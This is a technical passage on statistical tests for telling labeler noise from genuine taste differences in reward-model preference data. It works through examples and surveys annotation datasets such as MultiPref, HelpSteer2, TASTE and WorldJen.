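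### Testing tastes before noise

Comparing rewards fitted separately to each group mixes differences in the groups' rewards with differences in their noise, because a noisier group gets smaller fitted rewards even when it values every response exactly as the others do.

Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to everyone. A careful group has a multiplier of 2, a careless group has a multiplier of 0.5, and each group votes 100 times on each pair.

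| Pair | Careful group's votes for the better response | Careless group's votes for it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 88 | 62 |
| B and C | 88 | 62 |
| A and C | 98 | 73 |

Comparing a model of identical groups directly with one that has separate rewards gives a test statistic of about 69 with 2 degrees of freedom, far above the threshold of 5.99. All of the 69 comes from a difference in noise, because a model in which the groups differ only in noise fits these votes as well as separate rewards do. The statistic for a difference in taste is therefore zero. A developer who ran only the direct test might wrongly conclude that the groups have different tastes and train two reward models.

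Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, addressed this problem in marketing research. They pointed out that the unit of utility in a logit model, the family to which Bradley-Terry belongs, shrinks as the random error grows. Two data sets can therefore produce different coefficients even if the people in both have identical utilities. The procedure that bears their names has two steps:

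1. Test the noise model against separate rewards. This asks whether the groups have the same tastes, apart from a common factor on all of one group's gaps.
2. If the noise model survives, test identical groups against it. This asks whether the groups are equally noisy.

If the first step rejects the noise model, the second step does not apply, because a multiplier describes how much larger one group's gaps are than another's, and that ratio changes from pair to pair when tastes differ.

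Standard software can fit the noise model when there are two groups. The analyst multiplies all the explanatory variables in the second group's data by a trial value, adds the first group's data and fits an ordinary logit model. Repeating this for many trial values shows which multiplier gives the highest likelihood. For reward models, the trial values should all be positive, because a negative multiplier can make groups with opposite tastes appear to agree.

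Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?*, used the procedure on a survey in Beijing. They asked 230 residents to choose between ways of traveling, such as a private car, a taxi or public transportation, with different costs and times. Each person answered three questions of each of four types, which differed in how the researchers generated the options and laid them out. The model had 14 parameters describing how people weighed the attributes, so fitting each type separately took 56. Sharing the weights while letting noise vary between types took 17, which leaves 39 degrees of freedom for the first step.

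The first statistic was 29.6, below the threshold of 54.6, so there was no evidence that people weighed the attributes differently across the four types of question. The second was 12.4 with 3 degrees of freedom, above the threshold of 7.8, so the noise did differ. The multipliers were 1 and 1.04 for two types and 0.76 and 0.74 for the other two. The noisier questions could offer the same means of transport twice, such as two car trips with different costs. Further tests traced the difference to this design choice and not to the layout.

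Here the same people gave noisier answers to differently constructed questions. Similarly, if a developer changes how response pairs are selected between two batches of annotation, the second batch could produce smaller rewards even though the labelers' tastes haven't changed. *Taste or Scale?* (2026), an article in *Medical Decision Making*, warns of the same confusion in health research, where differences in how consistently people choose can be mistaken for differences in what they prefer.

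The procedure can also stop at the first step. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* compared choices made in South Africa and Zimbabwe. The test rejected equal preferences (statistic = 44.47, p < 0.01), so the researchers could not test for a difference in noise and modeled the two countries separately.

### Whether everyone leans the same way

Rejecting the noise model doesn't prove that tastes differ, because noise can depend on the pair. Doctors may find one comparison easy and lawyers another, even if both groups rank the responses identically.

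Si tests a weaker assumption that allows for this. The assumption requires only that everyone lean the same way on each pair. One person may choose A over B 95% of the time and another 55%, and the strength of each person's preference can vary freely between pairs. If people fail this test, no pattern of noise around a shared ranking can explain their choices.

The data came from 31 people who each answered 17 two-option questions ten times. The unrestricted model uses each person's observed choice rate on each question. The restricted model has one direction for each question. People whose choices lean in that direction keep their observed rate, and people who lean the other way get a rate of 50%, the closest value the assumption allows. The test uses the best-fitting of the 2¹⁷ possible sets of directions, which can be found one question at a time because each question contributes its own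 term to the likelihood.

The test statistic was 3,363.02. Its exact distribution is hard to calculate, so Si compared it with a chi-squared distribution with 527 degrees of freedom, one for each of the 31 × 17 choice rates. Si deliberately used too many degrees of freedom, which makes rejection harder. The statistic still exceeded the 5% threshold of about 582, and the test rejected the hypothesis of a shared direction of preference with p < 0.001.

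But the reported statistic of 3,363 looks too high. A person who goes against the chosen direction all ten times adds 20 log 2, or about 13.9. Because the test picks the better-fitting direction, a question answered by 31 people can add at most 15 times that amount. The maximum for 17 questions is therefore about 3,535. The statistic could reach 3,363 only if people split almost evenly on nearly every question and hardly ever changed their answers. A statistic one fifth as large would still lead to rejection at the 0.1% level.

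This test also treats the ten answers as independent, whereas Si's main test allows for people repeating their earlier answers. An indifferent person who picks an option at random and then sticks to it would appear to have a firm preference, so a group of such people could fail the test without having different tastes.

A rejection also does not show how many people disagree. If 28 people always gave the same answers and three always gave the opposite, the statistic would be about 707, enough to reject. A developer would still need to find out whether those three had unusual tastes or had misread the instructions.

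### Comparing groups without fitting rewards

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. For pairwise comparisons, it checks whether two groups of labelers have the same choice rate on every pair. Gorman's condition, applied to labelers, requires equal choice probabilities, so the test checks that condition for groups without assuming that choices follow a logistic curve or even a consistent ranking.

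*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) develops such tests for comparisons and for full or partial rankings. The test for comparisons requires essentially no assumptions about how people choose. In one application, people's direct comparisons did not match the comparisons inferred from their ratings. Developers who convert ratings into comparisons, as Lamparth and colleagues did with the clinicians' scores, therefore can't assume that the raters would have made those choices directly.

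A simple statistic for such a test is the squared difference between the groups' choice rates, corrected for chance. Suppose group 1 chooses A in x of m votes and group 2 chooses it in y of n. If the true rates are p and q, then

x(x − 1)/(m(m − 1)) − 2xy/(mn) + y(y − 1)/(n(n − 1))

equals (p − q)² on average, by the same reasoning as in Makur and Singh's test. With 14 of 20 votes in one group and 8 of 20 in the other, the raw squared difference is 0.09 and the corrected one is 0.066. One adds the corrected values over all pairs. Pairs on which either group cast fewer than two votes can't contribute.

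To see how large the total could be by chance, one can shuffle the group labels thousands of times and recalculate it each time. The shuffling should move whole people between groups, not single votes. Suppose half of all labelers like long responses, and each group consists of ten labelers drawn at random. One group might include seven who like long responses and the other only four. With 1,000 votes from each labeler, a test that treats every vote as independent would find an overwhelming difference between the groups, even though it came from chance differences in who was drawn. Shuffling people accounts for this chance variation. The likelihood-ratio tests have the same weakness, and simulating them with whole labelers corrects it.

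A two-sample test compares only choice rates, so it can't distinguish a group with noisier choices from one with different preferences. But if one group's rate is clearly above 50% and the other's is clearly below it, noise around a shared ranking can't explain the difference.

Psychometricians have a related method for finding items that divide people. They call a test question invariant if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever group they belong to. Otherwise, the question shows differential item functioning. For example, a mathematics problem about baseball may be harder for students who have never seen the game than for equally able students who have.

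The same idea works for raters who approve or reject responses. Under the Rasch model, if a rater approves exactly one of two responses, A and B, the rater's severity doesn't affect which one it is likely to be. Suppose two groups each have 100 such raters, and 70 in the first group approved A compared with 40 in the second. The difference is about 4.5 standard errors, and severity can't explain it. Extra noise can't either, because it would move the second group's rate toward 50% but not below.

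Disagreement over one pair doesn't show which response the groups judge differently. If the groups agree about the gaps among A, C, D and E, and disagree only about gaps that involve B, then B is probably the source of the disagreement. This inference treats the other four responses as anchors, meaning items that both groups judge alike. Anchors may let a developer keep one reward for most responses and model the few divisive ones separately. But if most responses divide the groups, no reliable anchors exist.

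### Predicting held-out votes

Chi-squared tests need many votes for each parameter. With 1,000 labelers and ten responses, the noise model has 1,008 parameters and the separate-rewards model has 9,000. Adding labelers adds parameters as well as votes, so it doesn't improve the chi-squared approximation.

In held-out prediction, developers set aside some votes from each labeler, fit all three models to the rest and compare how well each one predicts the votes set aside. A larger model gets no automatic advantage, because parameters that only fit chance patterns make its predictions worse.

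If all pairs were equally common in the population divided 60-40, a perfect pooled model would predict 55.6% of votes correctly, and a model that knew each labeler's rewards would predict 78.1%. The average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actual vote, would be 0.99 bits for the pooled model and 0.74 for the model that knew each labeler's rewards. A model that gave each option a 50% probability would have a loss of 1 bit, so judging by the pooled model's loss, labelers would appear to choose almost at random.

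Loss is a better test of the noise model than the share of correct predictions. Giving labelers different positive multipliers changes the predicted probabilities but never which response is predicted to win, so better estimates of noise can lower the loss without changing the share of correct predictions.

To test whether labelers' votes reveal personal tastes, a study can hold out some of each labeler's votes and train on the rest. It can instead hold out all the votes of some labelers to test whether group membership predicts what new people will choose. This second test matters more when a reward model has to serve users who never labeled anything. If a labeler judged the same pair more than once, all of those votes should go in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise a model could do well by remembering earlier answers.

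The pooled and separate-rewards models may predict held-out votes equally well even when labelers differ greatly. With only three votes from each labeler, for example, a model may have too little data to learn their separate rewards. Developers can improve models that have parameters for each labeler by pulling those parameters toward the average, using another set of held-out votes to choose how far. If personal rewards still don't improve the predictions, the data don't justify using them, whether or not the labelers' tastes differ.

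### Reassigning the labelers

Developers could test the assignment standard directly by changing which labelers supply the votes and observing whether the fitted reward moves, much as Gorman's theorem moves income between consumers. The following procedure is a proposal, not an established test:

1. Choose pairs that labelers from two groups have judged. Suppose there are 50 labelers in each group.
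2. Form two panels with no members in common. The first has 40 labelers from group 1 and 10 from group 2, and the second has 10 and 40. Give both panels the same number of votes on every pair.
3. Fit a pooled reward model to each panel and measure how much the reward gaps change between them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times with panels drawn at random from all 100 labelers, using a new random seed for each training run. This shows how much the gaps change because of sampling and training alone.
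5. Conclude that the reward depends on who judged if the change in step 3 is larger than 95% of the changes in step 4.

If group 1 has rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and group 2 has the opposite rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the first panel's fitted rewards are about 1.04, 0.52 and 0, and the second panel's are about 0, 0.52 and 1.04. A panel with equal numbers from both groups would give A, B and C the same fitted reward, so the fit would not show that the groups disagree.

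If the groups differ only in noise, changing the panel changes the size of the gaps between rewards but not their order. With the earlier careful and careless groups, the panel with mostly careful labelers gives rewards of about 2.9, 1.5 and 0, and the other gives about 1.3, 0.7 and 0. Developers can therefore multiply one panel's rewards by the factor that brings them closest to the other's and check the remaining difference. This resembles the first step of Swait and Louviere's procedure. The comparison is only approximate, because a mixture of noise levels doesn't shrink all gaps in exactly the same proportion.

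The reassignment check has two advantages over the likelihood-ratio tests. It works with any reward model, including large neural networks, for which a parameter count isn't useful. It also measures how much the reward would change under a realistic change of labelers, whereas the test of Gorman's condition on Spanish households gives only a pass or fail. A developer might find that the change in reward is statistically significant but too small to affect a trained policy.

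The check covers only the changes developers try. Changing a panel's share of each nationality may leave the reward the same even if changing its share of experts would not. The check is most informative when the panels match a decision the developer faces, such as whether to replace one annotation company with another or to send medical questions only to doctors.

### Subgroups that nobody recorded

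Dividing labelers by company, country or age can miss important differences in their preferences. Suppose half the labelers in each of two countries like short responses and the other half like long ones. The two countries then have identical choice rates, so comparing them shows no difference.

A test for hidden subgroups needs only two votes per person. If all labelers have the same rewards and noise level, knowing how someone voted on one pair doesn't help predict their vote on another. Developers can check this by shuffling the votes on each pair among the people who judged it, which leaves every pooled choice rate unchanged but removes any correlation between votes from the same person.

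If the two groups with opposite tastes are equal in size, the pooled votes split 50-50 on every pair. But if each labeler judges A against B and B against C, 60.7% will choose either A and then B, or B and then C. Shuffling the labeler identities lowers this share to 50%. With about 90 labelers, the difference is twice its standard error.

Two votes by the same person can also be correlated because some labelers are noisier than others, and a careful labeler tends to pick the better response both times. This doesn't happen on evenly split pairs if labelers share a ranking, because the two responses then have equal rewards and everyone chooses at random. A correlation between a person's votes on evenly split pairs therefore points to different tastes or to habits such as favoring the response on the left. Randomizing the order of the responses separately for each vote removes the effect of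 that habit.

To describe hidden differences rather than just detect them, economists often assume that people's tastes follow a bell-shaped distribution. Some researchers have argued that much of the apparent variation in tastes is really variation in how noisy people's choices are. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* presents a model that includes both kinds of variation and compares it with simpler models on ten data sets. Such models don't need predefined groups. But each person's tastes and noise level are inferred from the same choices, so how the variation is divided between the two depends partly on the assumed distributions.

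Another test sorts labelers into clusters by how they vote and then compares the clusters. If both steps use the same votes, the comparison will show differences even among identical labelers, because the sorting groups people whose votes are similar by chance. Forming the clusters from one half of each labeler's votes and comparing them on the other half avoids this problem.

### What the data must contain

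These tests all require a stable identifier for each labeler. It can be an anonymous code, but it must always refer to the same person, so a shared account is not enough. Comparisons between known groups also require a record of each labeler's group, preferably made before anyone looks at the votes.

Most of the tests require labelers to judge some of the same pairs. If each pair goes to only one person, a difference between two labelers' votes may come from the pairs rather than the labelers. A developer can solve this without duplicating the whole dataset. For example, 100 labelers could all compare three responses to each of ten prompts, which makes 30 pairs and 3,000 votes. If the labelers formed two groups of 50, the difference between the groups' choice rates on one pair would have a standard error of at most 10 percentage points, and a test on all 30 pairs could detect much smaller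 differences. Using three responses per prompt would also provide the loops that tests on pooled comparisons need.

Developers can measure how noisy each labeler is by collecting repeated votes on the same pair, without assuming that the Bradley-Terry model holds. Repeated votes are most useful if labelers no longer remember their first answer, so developers should spread them over several sessions and change the order of the responses. Three votes are too few to establish at the 5% level that a person prefers the less popular response, because someone choosing at random would pick it all three times in one case out of eight. Five votes out of five for that response are enough, since chance would produce them only about 3% of the time.

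The chi-squared thresholds can be misleading when individual labelers have cast few votes, even if the total is large enough. As in the cycle test, developers can get better thresholds by simulating votes from the smaller model and fitting both models to them. Each simulated labeler should vote on exactly the pairs that the real labeler judged.

Testing many pairs separately makes false alarms more likely. If labelers share a reward and a developer tests 30 pairs at the 5% level, the chance of at least one rejection is about 79%. A single test on all the pairs together avoids this. To find which pairs are responsible, the developer can divide the 5% by the number of tests and use the result as the threshold for each one, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. Jin, Jiang and colleagues ran four tests, so each would need a p-value below 1.25%. Both of their rejections meet this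 threshold, with p-values of about 0.6% and 0.2%.

A developer who checks the results repeatedly as votes arrive, and stops at the first significant one, raises the chance of a false positive just as running many tests would. Makur and Singh prove error bounds for their test that hold throughout data collection. For the other tests, the simplest precaution is to decide on the groups, the pairs and the number of votes before collecting any votes.

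## What existing annotation data show about the conditions

In the datasets researchers have examined, labelers agree more often than they would by chance. They also differ in how noisy their labels are, how they use rating scales and, probably, what they want. For tasks with a right answer, a shared ranking with a different amount of noise for each labeler describes the labels well. It might also describe judgments of chatbot responses, images and videos, but in most datasets researchers can't tell extra noise from different tastes.

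### Noise within and between people

The clearest measurement of noise comes from a perception task. Xing's *Attention Limited Reward Learning* reanalyzes an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. Everyone had the same goal, and the experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was. Xing fitted a logistic curve to each person's choices, and the slope, which corresponds to the multiplier in the noise model, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. If one bar was better by a single step, the least sensitive person would pick it 61% of the time and the most sensitive person 94%. Each person made about 1,270 choices, too many for chance to explain such a spread.

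People also took longer over closer pairs, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Response time gave some information about the size of the gap, while a single choice gave almost none. Annotation platforms usually record response times, so developers could use them to help separate close pairs from hard ones. Response times may be less useful for comparing chatbot responses, because a labeler who overlooks an error can decide quickly.

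Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026), in *WORLDJEN*, measured agreement on which of two videos annotators preferred. Six models generated videos from the same 50 prompts, which made 750 pairs, and seven annotators cast 2,696 votes on them. On average, two annotators agreed 66.9% of the time. One annotator, a co-author of the paper, judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time.

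If everyone had the co-author's rewards and noise level, two different people would agree as often as the co-author's two sets of votes did. On a pair where each vote goes to A with probability p, both agreement rates would be p² + (1 − p)². The co-author's two sets of votes agreed 89.7% of the time, while different people agreed 66.9% of the time. This gap is evidence against identical labelers, unless the co-author was repeating choices from memory.

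But the difference isn't evidence of different tastes, because noise alone could produce it. Suppose the other annotators share the co-author's ranking but choose the better video only 79% of the time. Two of them would then agree about 67% of the time, since 0.79² + 0.21² ≈ 0.67. Separating noise from taste would require the other annotators to judge the same pairs twice too. If they were only noisy, they would repeat their own choices about 67% of the time, whereas if they had steady tastes of their own, they would repeat them much more often.

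The annotators differed in how they described the strength of their preferences. They marked each choice as "much", "clearly" or "slightly" better. An annotator with a background in visual art chose "much better" for 62.6% of votes, and one with a background in mathematics did so for 5.2%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit doesn't use these labels, but Inbasekar and colleagues weighted the votes 3, 2 and 1 for a separate score. In that score, the artist's average vote counted 43% more than the mathematician's. Differences in how annotators use the scale can therefore affect a reward model that uses the strength of preferences. Lamparth and colleagues also modeled such differences among the clinicians in MENTAT.

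Noise can depend on the content as well as on the person. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had scored nearly the same content more than once on a scale of about 100 points. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM and in 240 of 673 in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Of 44 large differences on identical content, Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 to content that gives people no basis for a preference, such as greetings.

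Comparisons would remove some of this inconsistency, because a change in a person's strictness between two sessions shifts the scores of both responses equally and cancels out. Noise that varies from prompt to prompt would remain.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators were also more lenient, giving harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. If the two halves had differed only by symmetric errors around shared ratings, their averages would have matched. Part of the link between inconsistency and leniency may come from the rating scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts when each prompt had only a few ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would improve a reward model.

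### Reasons for disagreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to explain disagreement in reward-model data in *Diverging Preferences*. They studied MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair of chatbot responses, and HelpSteer2, whose annotators scored both responses. After leaving out pairs with only ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators favored different responses on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten categories, six of which are shown in the table. The percentages overlap because a pair could have several reasons.

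| Apparent reason for the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. The amount of disagreement alone doesn't establish this. If each of four annotators independently picked the better response 88% of the time, 40% of pairs would have at least one dissenting vote. The categories don't establish it either, because the researchers categorized only disputed pairs, and undisputed pairs may differ just as much in length. Noise is a less natural explanation when annotators strongly prefer opposite responses,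 as they did on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

We could conclude that length divides people only if we found the same people choosing the shorter response on many different prompts. Later work pays more attention to whether disagreement is consistent in this way. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. These sources can interact. For example, a person's background may determine how they read an ambiguous request, so the ambiguity produces a consistent difference between groups.

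Annotators may disagree consistently because they interpret the instructions differently, even if they want the same things. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If each applies their own reading consistently, their repeated votes would look like a difference in taste. Clearer instructions might remove the disagreement.

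### Combining two sets of instructions

Different instructions can make a pooled reward model fail even if the labelers are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators followed instructions to choose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves doesn't receive the instruction as part of its input.

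To measure the effect, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. The variance represents influences that the model can't see, such as the instruction or the person judging. They then calculated the explained variance,

r² = variance of the predicted means / (variance of the predicted means + average predicted variance).

A lower r² means that hidden influences matter more. The first model in the table assumes that the rewards for each response follow a normal distribution. The second spreads them over a fixed set of values without assuming a normal distribution.

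| Training data | r², normal distribution | r², fixed set of values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both models, r² falls when the labels are combined, which is what hidden instructions should produce. The individual values are harder to interpret because the two models give very different figures for the same helpfulness data, so 0.89 doesn't measure how far labelers agreed. Random errors can also increase the predicted variance, so a low r² doesn't show that labelers' tastes differ.

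Siththaranjan and colleagues tested ordinary reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness labels gave the harmful answer a higher reward than a safe one in 3.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at predicting which of two ordinary responses people found more helpful. Developers who record whether labelers were told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness can fit a separate reward model for each and decide openly how to weigh them.

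### A shared order or factions

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish noise around a shared ranking from factions with incompatible tastes. They divided ten professional designers into two groups of five. For each prompt, four image models each produced a design, and every designer in a group compared all six pairs. The designers used nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony, with 80 prompts for each criterion.

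Agreement was weak but well above chance. Two designers in the same group ordered about 58% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% for random rankings. To look for factions, Zhu and colleagues counted the prompts on which majority preferences formed a cycle, as in Kendall and Smith's test. Five random rankings of four designs produce such a cycle 21.1% of the time. The designers' rates ranged from 6.2% to 15.0%, and four of the nine rates were significantly below 21.1%. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that factions would raise the rate and a weak shared order would lower it, so they concluded there were no factions.

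That conclusion doesn't follow, because a group can split into factions without producing cycles. Suppose four designers always rank the designs A, B, C, D and a fifth always ranks them in reverse. The majority always agrees with the four, so there is never a cycle. The average Kendall's tau between two designers is 0.2, which is within the range of 0.10 to 0.22 that Zhu and colleagues found across the nine criteria. They also found cycle rates of 10.7% in people's rankings of sushi and 14.6% in their ratings of films. Both are below 21.1%, although people surely differ in their tastes in food and films.

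In the group that judged aesthetics, one designer was in the pair that disagreed most on each of the five criteria. In the other group, one person was in the most divided pair on three of the four criteria. Each of them could be noisier than their colleagues or have different tastes. Fitting the three nested models to each group's votes would help distinguish these explanations, since the data record who made every comparison.

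Zhu and colleagues also trained small models to predict the designers' choices. The best model that scored each image separately, as a reward model does, was right on 58.3% of held-out comparisons. A model that considered both images together was right on 61.1%. Scoring images separately may therefore miss something about how designers compare them, but a gain of this size could also mean that the second model learned more efficiently from a small dataset.

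### Ranking systems and scoring responses

A pool of labelers can rank whole systems reliably even if its verdicts on single responses are unreliable. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts with graduate degrees in the relevant field judged each pair of responses (*ResponseRank*, 2025). *Whose Gold?* (Jha, August 2026) compared the two pools, mainly on the 2,885 of 10,461 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a verdict, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

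Jha found similar rates in MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. The benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts gave different verdicts on 30.5% of 246 comparable cases and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

Noise alone could produce these rates of opposite winners. Suppose there are no ties and every annotator, expert or crowdworker, picks the better response 82% of the time. When both pools are unanimous, they would name opposite winners in about 9% of cases. The two experts in MultiPref also disagreed on 50.1% of all pairs, which means much of the disagreement was within the pools.

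The models' win rates give better evidence of a difference between expert and crowd labels. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appeared in about 3,500 comparisons on average, so if all votes were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point or less. But only 227 people cast the votes, and chance differences in who joined each pool could explain some of the remaining variation.

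Despite the disagreement over single responses, the two pools in MultiPref ranked its six models in the same order, and the two pools in MT-Bench also agreed on their ranking. A win rate averages over thousands of pairs, so errors in a model's favor largely cancel errors against it. The ranking changes only if the remaining shift is larger than the gap between two neighboring models. In MultiPref, the closest two models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places.

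With more models, the gaps between neighbors become smaller. Jha had no larger leaderboard to test, so calculated the effect of spreading ten models evenly over the same range of win rates. Neighbors would be 2.2 points apart, and each of the nine neighboring pairs would have about a 20% chance of swapping. The chance of at least one swap would be 86%, rising to more than 99.9% with 20 models. But a single swap between close neighbors is a small error, and most of the ranking would stay the same.

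The WorldJen study found the same pattern. An automated judge ranked the six video models in exactly the same order as the pooled human votes, although two people agreed on only two thirds of the pairs. The models differed enough in quality that individual disagreements didn't affect the order. The LM Arena cycle test also used scores for whole models, so its small misfit doesn't show that a reward model would score single answers accurately.

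Reinforcement learning uses the reward for each response, so if the reward model favors the wrong response to one prompt, the policy learns to give that response, and an opposite error on another prompt doesn't correct it. For this reason, Jha expects differences between annotator pools to affect reward models. Jha didn't train any reward models but did test three language models as judges of single pairs. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

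Under the fit standard, a pooled reward model should give nearly equal rewards to two responses if labelers are evenly divided, so small reward gaps should identify the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models and tested them on held-out pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models were slightly worse than random guessing at identifying the contested pairs, while models that predicted a mean and a variance for each response were better than guessing. This difference does not show up in average accuracy. On MultiPref, the best mean-and-variance model predicted annotators' choices with 66.4% accuracy, compared with 66.3% for the best ordinary model.

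### Which datasets can test the conditions

Many well-known datasets can't be used to tell the conditions apart. PRISM identifies its participants, but each conversation has only one, so two people never judge the same responses. *MixDPO* (2026) reports that about 115 people labeled HH-RLHF and that the release doesn't record who judged what.

HelpSteer2 has several judgments of each pair. The original release contained only their averages, but an update added the individual annotations, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). Testing whether annotators have stable preferences also requires annotator IDs. Loops of comparisons are rare in both HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) trained on both datasets and found that most prompts had only one pair of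 responses. They prove that a prompt's noise level can't be separated from its reward gap using a single pair.

Four datasets are more suitable. The largest is Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). It contains 233,319 comparisons, and *MixDPO* counts 3,196 annotators.

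| Dataset | Overlap between people | Most useful for testing | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses | Whether countries differ and whether personal tastes persist across prompts | Most of the data has less overlap |
| MultiPref | 4 people judged each pair | Whether personal tastes persist across prompts | Fewer than half of the prompts can have the three pairs that a loop requires |
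| TASTE | 5 designers judged every pair among four images | The three nested models | Only five people in each group |
| WorldJen | 3 people judged every pair among six videos for each prompt | The three nested models | Only three people judged all the pairs |

MultiPref's annotators cast an average of about 184 votes each, enough to test predictions of held-out votes. TASTE and WorldJen have complete loops of comparisons for every prompt but too few people to represent a large population. If annotators only pick their favorite from a set of responses, researchers can't use the pooled choices from that set to test the Bradley-Terry model, because some reward exactly reproduces the share of annotators who chose each response. They have to compare the same people's choices across several sets instead.

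Ratings and comparisons of the same responses would also help test for personal offsets and scales. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides 31,250 human ratings and comparisons, with several people judging each item. If people's ratings imply a different order from their comparisons, personal offsets are one possible cause. Checking this requires knowing which ratings and comparisons came from the same person.

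Even when enough labelers judge the same items, a dataset can still hide differences in taste if the responses are too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers had selected three of the four to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. People in every country varied widely in the values they preferred, though some of the variation was chance because each person's score on a value dimension averaged only a few choices.

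The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models. Nearly all of the models' English responses leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and the responses matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When a model generated four responses independently, the set included one with traditional values just 15% of the time. Labelers who disagree about religion could appear to share a reward because they never saw responses that differed on it.

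Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised the figure from 15% to 60%, and Community Alignment uses this method. This method makes differences in taste easier to detect, but it also changes the mix of alternatives, which can alter the pooled ranking.
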